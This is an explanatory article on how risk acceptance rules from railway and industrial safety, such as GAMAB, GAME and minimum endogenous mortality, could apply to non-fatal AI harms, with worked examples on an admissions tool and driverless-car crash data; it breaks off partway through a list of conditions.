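# Risk Acceptance Principles for AI Harms Other Than Deaths

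## Residual risk and the rules for accepting it

A risk acceptance principle is a general rule for deciding whether the risk left in a system is low enough to accept. Regulators and engineers developed the best-known principles for railways, nuclear power stations and chemical plants, where they most wanted to prevent deaths. Companies that build AI systems now face the same decision about other harms, from unfair treatment and lost money to disasters that have never happened.

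In an invented example, a provider (a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market) sells a tool that ranks university applicants. Each year 20,000 qualified people apply, and the first version mistakenly ranked 600 of them below the cut-off. The provider retrained the tool and added a human check on borderline files, which reduced the number to 100. Further checks would cost more and catch fewer mistakes. Someone at the company must now decide whether 100 wrongful rejections a year are acceptable. The European Commission lists automated admissions systems among the high-risk uses of AI because they can shape a person's education and livelihood, and it names the rights to education and non-discrimination as those at stake. The EU AI Act requires that the remaining risk in such a tool "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). According to the National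 Law Review, this duty applies from 2 December 2027.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

The UK product regulator OPSS defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". In the admissions case, the hazard is the tool's tendency to misread certain files. Risk combines the probability of harm from a hazard with the severity of that harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives this as the AI Act's definition, and most of safety engineering uses a similar one.

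The definitions cover different kinds of harm, which matters for AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs safety-relevant changes to railways, ties risk to the frequency of accidents and incidents. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects has not been in an accident. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk more widely, as the chance that someone or something of value "will be adversely affected in a stipulated way". This includes losing a university place. The word "stipulated" also means that anyone estimating a risk must first specify the harm.

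Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. In the example, it is the 100 errors, while the original 600 are what engineers call the inherent risk. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, explain that some risk always remains because resources are limited and removing every risk is rarely practical or even physically possible. We therefore have to decide where to stop reducing it.

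Two measures describe how the remaining harm falls on people. Individual risk is the probability that a particular person suffers harm in a given period, usually a year. Engineers nearly always mean death by "harm" here. *Risk Acceptance Criteria in the Landbased Process Industry* (Lundteigen, 2009) defines the yearly figure as the probability that a specific individual has a fatal accident. In the admissions example, the average individual risk for a qualified applicant is 1 in 200. But suppose that 60 of the 100 errors fall on the 2,000 applicants with vocational certificates, which the tool handles poorly. Their risk is 3 in 100, as high as the average for all applicants before the provider did any work. For the other 18,000, it is about 1 in 450. HSE warns that a hazard in its own field can likewise pose a low average risk and still bear unfairly on a vulnerable group.

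Societal risk is the risk of events that harm many people at once. Analysts describe it by how often events of each size occur. HSE reserves the term for accidents that kill several people, but the admissions tool has an equivalent. An average of 100 errors a year could come from 100 separate misreadings every year, or from one faulty update every 20 years that misplaces 2,000 people in one night. If people are affected at random, the individual risk is the same in both cases. The second would bring down the university's admissions office and probably a minister, but only the societal measure distinguishes it from the first.

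The provider needs a principle and a criterion to turn any of these numbers into a decision. The railway regulation defines a risk acceptance principle as the rule for concluding whether the risk from a hazard is acceptable. Risk acceptance criteria are the terms of reference for judging a specific risk, and are used to decide when it is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. For example, "The tool must do no worse than the staff who used to read the files" is a principle. "The tool may wrongly reject no more than 1 in 150 qualified applicants" is a criterion, which would follow from that principle if the staff had made errors at that rate. At a university where the staff had made fewer errors, the same principle would lead to a stricter criterion.

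Haugen and Rausand cite a Norwegian standard, NS 5814, which requires organisations to set their acceptance criteria before they analyse the risk. Otherwise, a provider could always pass by choosing the limit after seeing the result.

### Tolerable and acceptable

HSE distinguishes between tolerable and acceptable risks, although the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. A tolerable risk is one that society as a whole is willing to live with for some benefit, confident that the risk is worth taking and that somebody is controlling it properly. It is still something to "keep under review and reduce still further", in Haugen and Rausand's phrasing. An acceptable risk is one that people will take "pretty well as it is". HSE acknowledges that a tolerable risk will not be acceptable to everyone, since some people would not agree to bear it without reservation.

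In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Lundteigen defines risk acceptance almost as HSE defines tolerability, and "risk acceptance" commonly covers both acceptable and tolerable risks. But the two place different obligations on the provider. If 100 wrongful rejections are acceptable in HSE's sense, the company can sell the tool and turn to other work. If they are merely tolerable, it has to point to a benefit, keep measuring them, and return to the problem when somebody finds a better way to read vocational certificates. The AI Act contains the word "acceptable", but it also requires providers to review risks throughout a system's life, so the duty is closer to HSE's "tolerable".

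Benefits to the people at risk are harder to identify in admissions than in HSE's usual cases. HSE's examples of benefits for which people tolerate risk include employment, cheaper production and a supply of electricity, and the people who bear those risks often share in the gains. The ranking tool saves the university staff time, but an applicant who is wrongly rejected gets almost nothing from that. HSE lists an uneven spread of risks and benefits among the features that make people demand strict regulation of a hazard, and the admissions tool has that feature even though no deaths are involved.

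### Equity, utility and technology

A provider that sets a limit on risk needs a reason for it, so that it can explain the limit to a rejected applicant who asks. HSE, citing research on how regulators decide, sorts these reasons into equity, utility and technology.

Equity starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this means a ceiling on individual risk, above which a risk is unacceptable however large the benefits to others. For the admissions tool, equity means considering the risk of 3 in 100 faced by the 2,000 applicants with vocational certificates, rather than the average risk of 1 in 200. HSE objects that regulators who apply equity alone tend to rely on worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality, and so overestimate risks, alarm the public, and pay disproportionately for protection.

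The utility principle compares the cost of a protective measure with the harm it prevents, usually in money. If a second human reader costs €200,000 a year and catches 50 of the 100 errors, each correction costs €4,000, and the provider should pay if preventing a wrongful refusal is worth more than that. A regulator can favour safety by requiring the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE objects to using utility alone because it ignores ethical objections to a hazard and sets no upper limit on what a person may have to bear. Utility can also conflict with equity over who should benefit from the same money. If errors in vocational files are expensive to correct, a provider applying only utility would spend the budget on cheaper corrections elsewhere, and the worst-off group would see no improvement.

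Under the technology view, a provider has done enough when it uses state-of-the-art controls, which include management and organisation as well as equipment. This reason is the easiest to apply because an inspector can check a practice more readily than a probability. But it ignores the balance of cost and benefit. HSE gives the example of a furniture maker who has to keep a workshop as clean as a medicines factory. Haugen and Rausand point out that the view also rests on the assumption that risks people have already accepted, even implicitly, should remain acceptable. If nobody examined the old practice, this assumption preserves its faults. For example, human admissions staff may have misjudged vocational certificates for decades.

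The three established rules draw on these reasons in different proportions.

- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be, taken as a whole, at least as safe as an equivalent existing one. It rests mainly on technology, since the performance of existing systems sets the standard.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) allows a new system to add only a small fraction to the lowest death rate from technical causes found in any age group. It is closest to equity, because the cap applies to each person and a benefit to others does not lift it.
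- Tolerability bands divide risk into a region that is unacceptable, a region that is tolerable if the operator reduces the risk as far as is reasonable, and a region that is broadly acceptable. HSE designed them to combine all the reasons: equity governs the top, utility predominates in the middle and at the bottom, and good practice supplements both throughout.

The numbers used throughout this body of practice are based on deaths. HSE says its bands can in principle apply to any hazard, but its numerical limits cover only the risk of individual or multiple deaths. MEM starts from a death rate. GAMAB does not mention death, but it comes from French guided transport, where "safe" had an obvious meaning.

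### What makes AI harms awkward for these rules

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest available level of capability, can cause very different kinds of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists economic harms such as AI-enabled cyber attacks, physical harms such as help with chemical or biological weapons, diffuse harms to society such as manipulation, and harms to rights such as discrimination. It notes that these "may seem incommensurable" when a developer tries to combine them into one verdict. For choosing an acceptance rule, it is more useful to group harms by the difficulty they pose for the rule. One system can then appear in several groups, as the admissions tool does.

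**Injury and financial loss** are the easiest non-fatal harms to handle. They happen to identifiable people at identifiable times, so an analyst can count them and estimate how often they will recur. Some regulators already limit non-fatal harm directly. For example, HSE sets workplace exposure limits for individual hazardous substances, mostly to address illness, without stating a probability of harm. Comparing these harms with deaths is harder, because a criterion in deaths per year does not specify how many broken wrists or emptied savings accounts are equivalent to one death, or whether anyone should make that conversion.

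**Rights violations** do not fit the basic definition of risk well. A rights violation is an interference with a legally protected right that the law does not justify, so the reason for an outcome matters as well as the outcome. Suppose two applicants have equally good files, and the tool loses one applicant's file through a random fault and marks the other applicant down for her nationality. Both lose a place, but only the second has suffered discrimination. Adding up gains and losses is also misleading. The university fills the same number of places either way, so someone else gains each place that a qualified applicant loses, and the total across all applicants may show almost no harm. The AI Act suggests that legislators may see rights differently. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers harm to health, property or the environment only when that harm is serious, but covers infringements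 of obligations that protect fundamental rights without that qualifier.

Ziosi and colleagues report, citing Yeung, that discrimination and other human-rights harms are hard to estimate even qualitatively. They also find that developers of frontier models mostly decide which risks to accept by using capability thresholds (levels of model performance that trigger extra safeguards), and that testing what a model can do is poorly suited to revealing whom it will treat unfairly.

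**Diffuse social harm** has no clear victim or date. For example, schools may begin coaching pupils to write for the ranking tool, and applicants may gradually stop believing that admissions are fair. This is not an individual risk, because no particular person suffers the harm, or a societal risk, because there is no event. HSE's broader category of "societal concerns" comes closest, since it includes lost trust in regulators and government. But HSE treats that loss chiefly as the aftermath of an accident, and describes decisions about it as "intensely political" and usually made case by case. None of the three rules can be applied to diffuse harm until someone picks a measurable proxy, such as survey trust or the number of appeals, and that choice largely determines the result.

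**Catastrophe** belongs among harms other than deaths, even though an AI-assisted pandemic would kill people, because a yearly death rate per person describes it badly. Suppose a system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which is about 1 in 8 million per person in a world of about eight billion. HSE's guideline for a broadly acceptable individual risk of death is 1 in a million, so the system would pass easily if judged by that figure alone.

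HSE would not judge it by that figure alone. It holds that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", and it has separate criteria for accidents that kill many people at once. But those criteria came from industrial sites with a surrounding population of limited size, and HSE cautions against applying them even to a burst dam. The improbable but extreme outcomes of an AI risk may also include damage that a death count leaves out, such as the collapse of the institutions that would organise a recovery. The 1 in 1,000 in the example was an assumption. Railway engineers can estimate such a number from decades of accident records, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that the relevant historical data do not exist for loss of control over an AI system.

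## GAMAB: no worse than the existing system

A company that applies GAMAB measures how dangerous an existing system is and shows that its new system is no worse. The principle sets no numerical limit of its own. In the wording Haugen and Rausand give for French guided transport (trains, metros, trams and other vehicles that run on a fixed guideway), the risk of a new system must be "globally at least as good as the one offered by any equivalent existing system". Norway's railway infrastructure owner applies a similar rule when it alters its network.

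### What the wording allows

"Globally" means that only the total counts. Suppose that on an old tram line, collisions with cars injure six people a year and falls on board injure four. New trams brake harder, so collisions injure three and falls injure six. The total drops from ten to nine, so the new trams pass, although standing passengers are worse off. Such offsetting can also hide harm to one group, which is a serious problem when the harm is a rights violation.

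STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) limits this freedom for automated road vehicles. (STRMTG is the French state's technical service for guided transport and ski lifts.) A company may offset a weakness in one part of the system with a gain in another, or with a stricter maintenance or operating rule, but it must justify doing so. It cannot take credit for injuries avoided because travellers switch from their cars to the new service.

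Haugen and Rausand read "at least" as requiring continuous improvement, while STRMTG describes GAMAB's aim as preventing any regression. STRMTG's reading fits the words better, since a system exactly as safe as its predecessor passes. Once the new tram is running, it can become the comparator for the next one, so safety can rise or stay the same but should not fall.

GAMAB can be applied only where there is an "equivalent existing system" to compare with. Where there is none, French law relies on a separate safety study.

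### GAME and the railway reference system

French law uses a principle similar to GAMAB, called GAME, "globalement au moins équivalent" (globally at least equivalent). Its current version for guided transport is Article 3 of *Décret n° 2017-440* (2017). The change from "as good" to "equivalent" makes little difference, but the decree is more precise. As STRMTG quotes it, the article protects users, operating staff and third parties, and requires the comparison to account for operating experience and changes in good engineering practice. The 2003 decree that first introduced GAME did not mention changes in good practice, which can raise the required level of safety even when no safer system has opened.

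GAME also compares levels of safety rather than machines. STRMTG explains that the two systems need not be alike in every respect, as long as they deliver comparable services.

EU railway law is narrower. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company can accept a risk by following codes of practice, by comparing its system with a similar "reference system", or by estimating the risk explicitly. A valid reference system has to meet four conditions:

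- It has proved in use that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today in the country that is introducing the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It runs under similar operational conditions.
- It runs under similar environmental conditions.

The company then compares the two systems hazard by hazard. If the reference system covers a hazard, the company may treat its risk as acceptable. Where the new system differs, the company has to show that the new system is still at least as safe, or add protective measures. This leaves much less room for offsetting than "globally" does. In the tram example, the company could not simply offset the new tram's extra falls with its fewer collisions.

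STRMTG sets its own conditions for the reference system in automated road transport. The reference must be the same type of system as the new one and have run for at least two years with a good record, normally in France or elsewhere in the EU. An approved independent body checks the choice. STRMTG also rules out any reference whose safety has proved unsatisfactory.

### The argument behind the rule

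GAMAB rests on an argument that its users rarely write out in full:

1. People accepted the risk of the existing system.
2. A risk that people have accepted remains acceptable.
3. The new system is no riskier than the existing one.
4. Therefore, the risk of the new system is acceptable.

The first premise is plausible for railways, where an authority has usually examined and approved the older system. Jan van Veen of the inspection company Lloyd's Register notes that the EU method starts from the premise that the present situation is safe (van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*). He thinks this is true of Western European railways because serious accidents there are so rare.

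The assumption that people have accepted the existing risk is much less plausible for roads. No authority ever approved the rate at which human drivers injure people. It results from the skill and care of millions of individual drivers, and other people endure it because they have to get to work and cross the street, not because they consented to it. In HSE's vocabulary, the risk is at best tolerable, which implies that somebody should keep reducing it, and a new system that only matches the old rate does not reduce it.

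The second premise fails because standards rise. A car without seat belts would have matched most of its competitors in 1960, and no regulator would approve it now. The lawmakers who adopted the rule seem to have recognized this. The EU condition that a reference system "would still qualify" for approval and the French clause on changes in good practice both prevent a company from relying on an outdated comparator.

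The third premise is a factual claim, but its truth depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose driverless taxis injure people at the same rate per mile as human drivers, but are so cheap that people travel twice as far. The number of injuries would double even though the risk per mile is no worse.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because people do not accept risks on size alone. Haugen and Rausand list other influences, including the benefit people get, how much control they have, and their greater aversion to one catastrophe than to many small accidents. Someone who accepts a certain risk as a driver may refuse the same risk as a passenger. And human drivers make their mistakes separately, whereas one faulty software update can affect a whole fleet on the same day. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the new system resembles the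 old one in whatever made people accept it.

GAMAB is therefore more convincing as a reason to reject a system than as a reason to accept one. A provider can hardly defend a new system that is more dangerous than the one it replaces and offers no extra benefit. But showing that the new system is only as dangerous as the old one doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

### Automated driving in France and Germany

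Automated driving is the area of AI where regulators have used the rule. France applies GAME to automated road transport of passengers and goods. A company must first follow any regulation or recognised technical standard that covers a hazard. If none exists, it can compare its system with an automated one already in service, or carry out a detailed risk analysis. Data on human driving are used in the risk analysis.

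STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) shows how to turn crash data into limits. STRMTG divides the number of French injury crashes from 2015 to 2019 by the distance travelled, keeping fatal and non-fatal crashes separate. Because police never hear of many minor injuries, it multiplies the non-fatal rate by 2.9 for motorways and 3.4 for other roads. Urban public transport needs no such correction. Finally, it multiplies every rate by 0.2. The table gives the results in crashes per billion kilometres.

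| Comparator | Fatal crashes, observed | Fatal crashes, limit | Non-fatal crashes, corrected for under-reporting | Non-fatal crashes, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1.89 | 0.38 | 113 | 23 |
| National roads | 7.92 | 1.58 | 312 | 62 |
| Other roads | 6.31 | 1.26 | 364 | 73 |
| Urban public transport | 28.4 | 5.68 | 577 | 115 |

The factor of 0.2 means that an automated vehicle has to be five times as safe as the existing average, so France has kept the form of GAMAB but dropped its second premise. STRMTG justifies the factor on the grounds that the proper comparison is with a competent and careful driver and that the EU has a policy of cutting road casualties.

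The separate limits are useful for harms other than deaths because a company cannot offset extra injuries with fewer deaths, or the other way round, and nobody has to decide how many injuries equal one death.

The permitted crash rate depends heavily on the comparator. An automated shuttle is allowed 4.5 times as many fatal crashes per kilometre if the company compares it with urban public transport rather than with traffic on "other roads". Part of the gap may come from measuring crashes per kilometre, since a bus carries far more people than a car. STRMTG lets companies combine the rows to match the service they plan to run, and evaluators can use the same figures to check the result.

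STRMTG then has companies divide the limit among the situations that could lead to a crash:

Σ (TFRᵢ × FRRᵢ) ≤ limit

Here, TFRᵢ is the rate at which the system creates dangerous situation *i*, and FRRᵢ is the probability that this situation turns into a crash. One of STRMTG's examples is a vehicle that drives through a red light. Suppose a company allots this situation 0.126 fatal crashes per billion kilometres, a tenth of the fatal limit for "other roads". If another vehicle is in the way 5% of the time and can never avoid the collision, the automated vehicle may run a red light at most 2.5 times per billion kilometres. The company then divides that allowance among the functions involved, such as detecting the light and deciding to brake, and then between outright failures and cases where a function works as designed but is not good enough.

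All these limits are averages, and STRMTG warns that meeting them does not excuse a company from fixing a particular junction that its vehicles handle badly.

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. This test is similar to GAMAB but slightly stricter, because automated driving that causes as much harm as human driving would fail. If the balance is positive, risks that engineers cannot remove do not prevent approval. But in unavoidable accidents, the commission rejected weighing one victim against another, and it held that the people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who have no part in creating them.

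### Driverless cars and human drivers

Most of the evidence on whether driverless cars pass such a test comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By September 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*).

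The two records are hard to compare because American companies must report even trivial bumps involving automated cars to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of all the crashes they studied, including those with a safety driver on board, were definitely or possibly serious enough to report. All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers.

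On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles, and the human rate was 4.06 (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). That implies about 64 Waymo crashes. If they happened independently, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6, well below the human rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for consistent mistakes in how the researchers judged the descriptions.

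The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog USA (2026), which called the human standard "way too low" in its headline. The reduction in crashes varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, though the San Francisco figure may partly reflect differences in what people report to the police.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the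 eleven types, so its better total does not seem to depend on the offsetting that "globally" permits.

Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Its September update gave the same 95% reduction, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo's rate is rounded, so it could represent two to four such crashes in 271 million miles. Even with four, the upper end of the 95% interval would be about 0.04 per million miles, less than a fifth of the benchmark.

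The benchmark differs by city. Human drivers have 0.39 of these crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a car with a rate of 0.2 would pass GAMAB in San Francisco but fail in Phoenix.

### How many miles it takes

Deaths are so rare that even a long record may not settle the comparison. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked this out in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American rate for 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous as that, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death would be

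P = e^(−*rn*), where *r* = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000.

To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse, testers must drive it far enough without a death that a car at the human rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting P to 0.05 gives *n* = 3.0 ÷ *r*, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

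The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common harms. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would be enough. For police-reported crashes, at 4.06 per million miles, less than a million miles would be enough. But to show that a car is five times as safe as the human average, as the French factor requires, a company would need almost 1.4 billion miles without a death. No company can drive that far before launch, which helps to explain why STRMTG divides its limit among individual functions that engineers can analyse and test.

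Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million needed for 95% confidence if no one is killed, but they have not been free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human rate also includes deaths in crashes that a given driver did nothing to cause, so excluding this one would bias the comparison. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. The national rate is also a poor match for taxis that drive mostly in cities.

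Parity on injuries can be tested sooner than parity on deaths, but it implies parity on deaths only if a driverless injury crash is about as likely to be fatal as a human one. This likelihood varies even among human drivers. In the French figures, there is one fatal crash for every 39 non-fatal ones on national roads, and one for every 60 on motorways. Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines directly. If they avoid mainly minor collisions, their injury rate could fall while their death rate stayed the same.

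A large reduction in injuries limits how high the death rate could be. With 81% fewer injury crashes, Waymo would cause more deaths per mile than human drivers only if each of its injury crashes were more than five times as likely to kill. With 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, each of those would have to be more than twenty times as likely to be fatal. Nothing in the published record suggests a difference that large, so Waymo's cars are probably safer than human drivers on deaths too. There would be no such margin if Waymo only matched human drivers on injuries. Neither result would account for a fault that has not yet occurred, such as an update that makes every car in the fleet misread the same signal.

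## Minimum endogenous mortality: a small share of everyday risk

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) sets a limit without reference to any earlier system. Haugen and Rausand, who note that Germany applies the rule to transport, derive the limit from everyday mortality in four steps:

1. Count the deaths that come from technology and everyday activity, including work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself projects, entertainment and sport. The yearly rate per person is the endogenous mortality, *R*.
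2. Find the age group with the lowest rate. In developed countries this is children aged 5 to 15, and their rate is the minimum endogenous mortality, *R*ₘ.
3. Take *R*ₘ to be 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 1 in 5,000.
4. Require that a new system does not raise *R*ₘ significantly, and set the largest permitted increase at 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, or 1 in 100,000.

The permitted increase is therefore 5% of the background. The background excludes deaths from illness, even though "endogenous" suggests causes inside the body. Using the safest age group makes the rule stricter, because adults drive and work with machinery, and 5% of their higher death rate would allow a larger increase.

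To use the limit, engineers have to convert it into a rate for the system. Suppose a commuter spends 500 hours a year on a driverless metro. The metro may cause at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ 500 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per passenger-hour, or one death per 50 million passenger-hours. For a tourist who rides for ten hours a year, the same limit would permit a rate 50 times as high, so designers have to base the rate on the heaviest users. Sykora (2018) describes a related effect for railway structures such as bridges. Most people spend so little time on or near them that limits on individual risk matter less than criteria for accidents with many victims, which determine how strong the structure must be.

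### Kuhlmann and the railway standard

Engineers commonly credit the idea to Albert Kuhlmann, a German who wrote *Introduction to Safety Science* (1986). Safety engineers had traditionally learned from accidents, and his book addressed the new problems that arose with large-scale technologies. A limit based on general mortality suits such technologies because it does not depend on their accident history.

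The rule spread through EN 50126, a railway standard from the European standards body CENELEC. The 1999 edition gave MEM as one example of a risk acceptance principle. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007), a guide to that edition, explained how to apply MEM but left the choice of safety targets to the railway and safety authorities. The guide also covered "differential risk aversion", which means setting a stricter limit on individual risk where a single accident could kill many people.

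CENELEC has since withdrawn the guide and replaced it with *Railway Applications* (2017), which describes MEM in an annex alongside ALARP and GAME. The annex is informative, so nobody has to follow it, and the standard sets no numerical safety targets for particular railways. An AI regulator that adopted the figure of 10⁻⁵ would be relying on a rule of thumb used by engineers.

### An outdated background rate

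The background figure is far too high for Europe today. In Western Europe, roughly 1 in 10,000 children aged 5 to 15 now dies each year from all causes, which is half the MEM rate for technical causes alone. Accidents account for perhaps a fifth of these deaths, which would put the true background near 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the official figure. These numbers are approximate, and rates are higher in parts of Eastern Europe, but the differences are too small to explain a tenfold discrepancy.

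If the background is 2 × 10⁻⁵, a system that uses its full allowance of 10⁻⁵ raises it by half, which is a significant increase. By the rule's own reasoning, the limit should have fallen. Keeping the share at 5% would mean lowering it to 10⁻⁶, the same as HSE's guideline for a broadly acceptable risk.

A regulator could defend 10⁻⁵ as small in absolute terms, but would then be relying on a judgement about what is negligible and would no longer need the death rate of children. Haugen and Rausand give an example of criteria for personnel that treat a yearly risk of 10⁻⁵ as negligible and set the maximum at 10⁻³.

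Another defence is that a limit that keeps falling may eventually become impossible to meet, and Haugen and Rausand insist that a criterion must be achievable. Railway data suggest that 10⁻⁶ is still achievable. According to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025), railway accidents in the EU killed 750 people in 2024. Spread over about 450 million inhabitants, that is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per person. Nearly two thirds of those killed were on the tracks without authorisation, and another quarter died at level crossings. The remaining deaths, about 67, come to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per inhabitant. Track workers and daily commuters face a higher risk than this average, and the limit has to hold for them too. Even so, the risk from the whole European railway network, averaged over the population, is about a sixth of what MEM would allow for one new system.

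### Twenty systems, or two hundred

An allowance of 5% is small only if few systems use it. Twenty systems that each add 10⁻⁵ together add 2 × 10⁻⁴, which doubles the official background. If 200 AI services each used the full allowance, a person exposed to all of them would face an extra risk of 2 × 10⁻³ a year, ten times the background. Over 80 years, this added risk alone would kill about 15% of people exposed to all 200.

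Most AI services could not come close to using their share. A translation app, for example, can rarely cause a death. But each of the 200 would comply with MEM, because it limits the risk from each system and not the number of systems. This mattered little for railways, since a city opens a new metro line perhaps once in a decade. But new AI services appear every day, and one person may use a dozen of them.

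Recalculating the background would not solve the problem, because deaths caused by the new systems would become part of it. If the authorities updated *R*ₘ after each system and granted the next one 5% of the new figure, twenty systems would multiply the background by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, instead of doubling it. They could prevent this compounding by letting the official figure fall but never rise.

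More directly, a regulator could set a shared budget that allows all AI services together to add 10⁻⁵, an average of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the 200. Someone would have to divide that budget, and MEM provides no basis for deciding whether a medical service deserves more of it than a game. Compliance would also be hard to show. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, 95% confidence that a service's rate is no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁸ requires about 60 million person-years of use without a death.

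The estimates in such a budget are also rough. Braband, de Stefano and Stutzbach, three Siemens railway engineers, report in *Risikoorientierte Beurteilung von potenziellen Sicherheitsmängeln* (2009) that experts agree quantitative risk analyses are at best correct to the order of magnitude. They therefore grade frequencies in steps of a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) and warn against implying greater precision. Suppose twenty systems each just meet the limit on paper, but every analysis underestimates the risk by one such step. Together they would add 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the official background. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but errors from a shared method would not, and providers of similar AI systems are likely to use similar methods.

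### What counts as one system

Because MEM sets an allowance for each system, a company could get five allowances by dividing one product into five. Railway engineers partly solve this problem under the 2017 standard by assessing risk for the whole railway and then deriving requirements for the parts that suppliers deliver. A signalling company therefore does not get its own allowance of 10⁻⁵ on top of the train builder's.

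A general-purpose AI model has no obvious equivalent of "the railway as a whole". The same model may run a tutoring app, a medical advice line and the voice controls in a car. In CENELEC's terms, the model is a generic product, which engineers analyse independently of any application. A medical advice service built on the model is a generic application, which suits many uses of one kind. The service as one hospital runs it is a specific application, meaning a particular installation.

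The limit depends heavily on which of these levels counts as the system. Suppose a model supports 50 applications. If each application counts as a system, a person who uses all of them could face an added risk of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year from a single model, two and a half times the official background. If the model counts as one system, each application gets an average of 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The provider would have to divide the model's total allowance among applications that other companies build, some of which do not exist when it releases the model.

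Counting the model once makes more sense for faults that all its applications share. If a model misreads drug doses, the error can appear in the hospital, the pharmacy and the advice line at once, and giving each a separate allowance would treat one hazard as three. Faults in one application, such as a badly designed screen, belong to that application's own share. The railway standard partly supports this division, since it includes an analysis of common causes and lets assessors rely on earlier independent assessments of a generic product, but not of a specific application.

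Updates raise a similar problem, because a provider may replace its model several times a year, and the allowances would add up if each version counted as new. The share allotted to the old version should instead pass to its replacement.

### Equal protection regardless of benefit

MEM has two advantages over GAMAB. It needs no predecessor, so a provider can apply it to a new kind of system, provided that someone can estimate the risk. It also gives each person the same protection, whereas GAMAB allows a lower risk for some people to offset a higher risk for others. A miner, whose job is already dangerous, gets the same limit of 10⁻⁵ as an office worker, rather than 5% of the miner's higher background risk.

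The equality applies only to one system at a time. Someone who depends on many automated services, for example because of a disability, can accumulate far more risk than someone who uses none, even if every service complies.

MEM also leaves out benefits. An AI service that advises patients whether to see a doctor might add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to each user's yearly risk of death through its mistakes, but lower that risk by 10⁻⁴ by catching illnesses early. The service would fail MEM, although its users would be safer with it. Applying the limit to the net increase in risk would not help, because MEM's background excludes deaths from illness, which are the deaths the service prevents.

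MEM also leaves out the cost of reducing risk. A provider whose system adds a risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ has to reduce it even if doing so costs billions, while a provider at 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ can stop even if a cheap software change would remove most of the remaining risk. The limit is the same whether or not the exposed person benefits. Haugen and Rausand advise people who set criteria to consider whether a risk falls on first, second or third parties, but MEM sets the same limit for a passenger who chose the train and a neighbour who never rides it.

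A limit per person does not restrict the total number of deaths. A tram line with 10,000 regular passengers that just meets the limit kills one of them every ten years on average. An AI service with a billion users could meet the same limit and kill 10,000 people a year. A system with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would also meet the limit, unless the regulator added a separate rule for large accidents.

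### What a version for other harms would need

MEM might still be useful for harms other than death if its method can be separated from its numbers. The method is to measure how often a harm already happens, and then allow a new system to add a small share. For this to make sense, three things have to be true of the harm:

- **Its background rate is measurable.** Haugen and Rausand want any risk measure to be observable with reasonable certainty, sensitive to change and hard to manipulate. Deaths meet this standard well because states register them.
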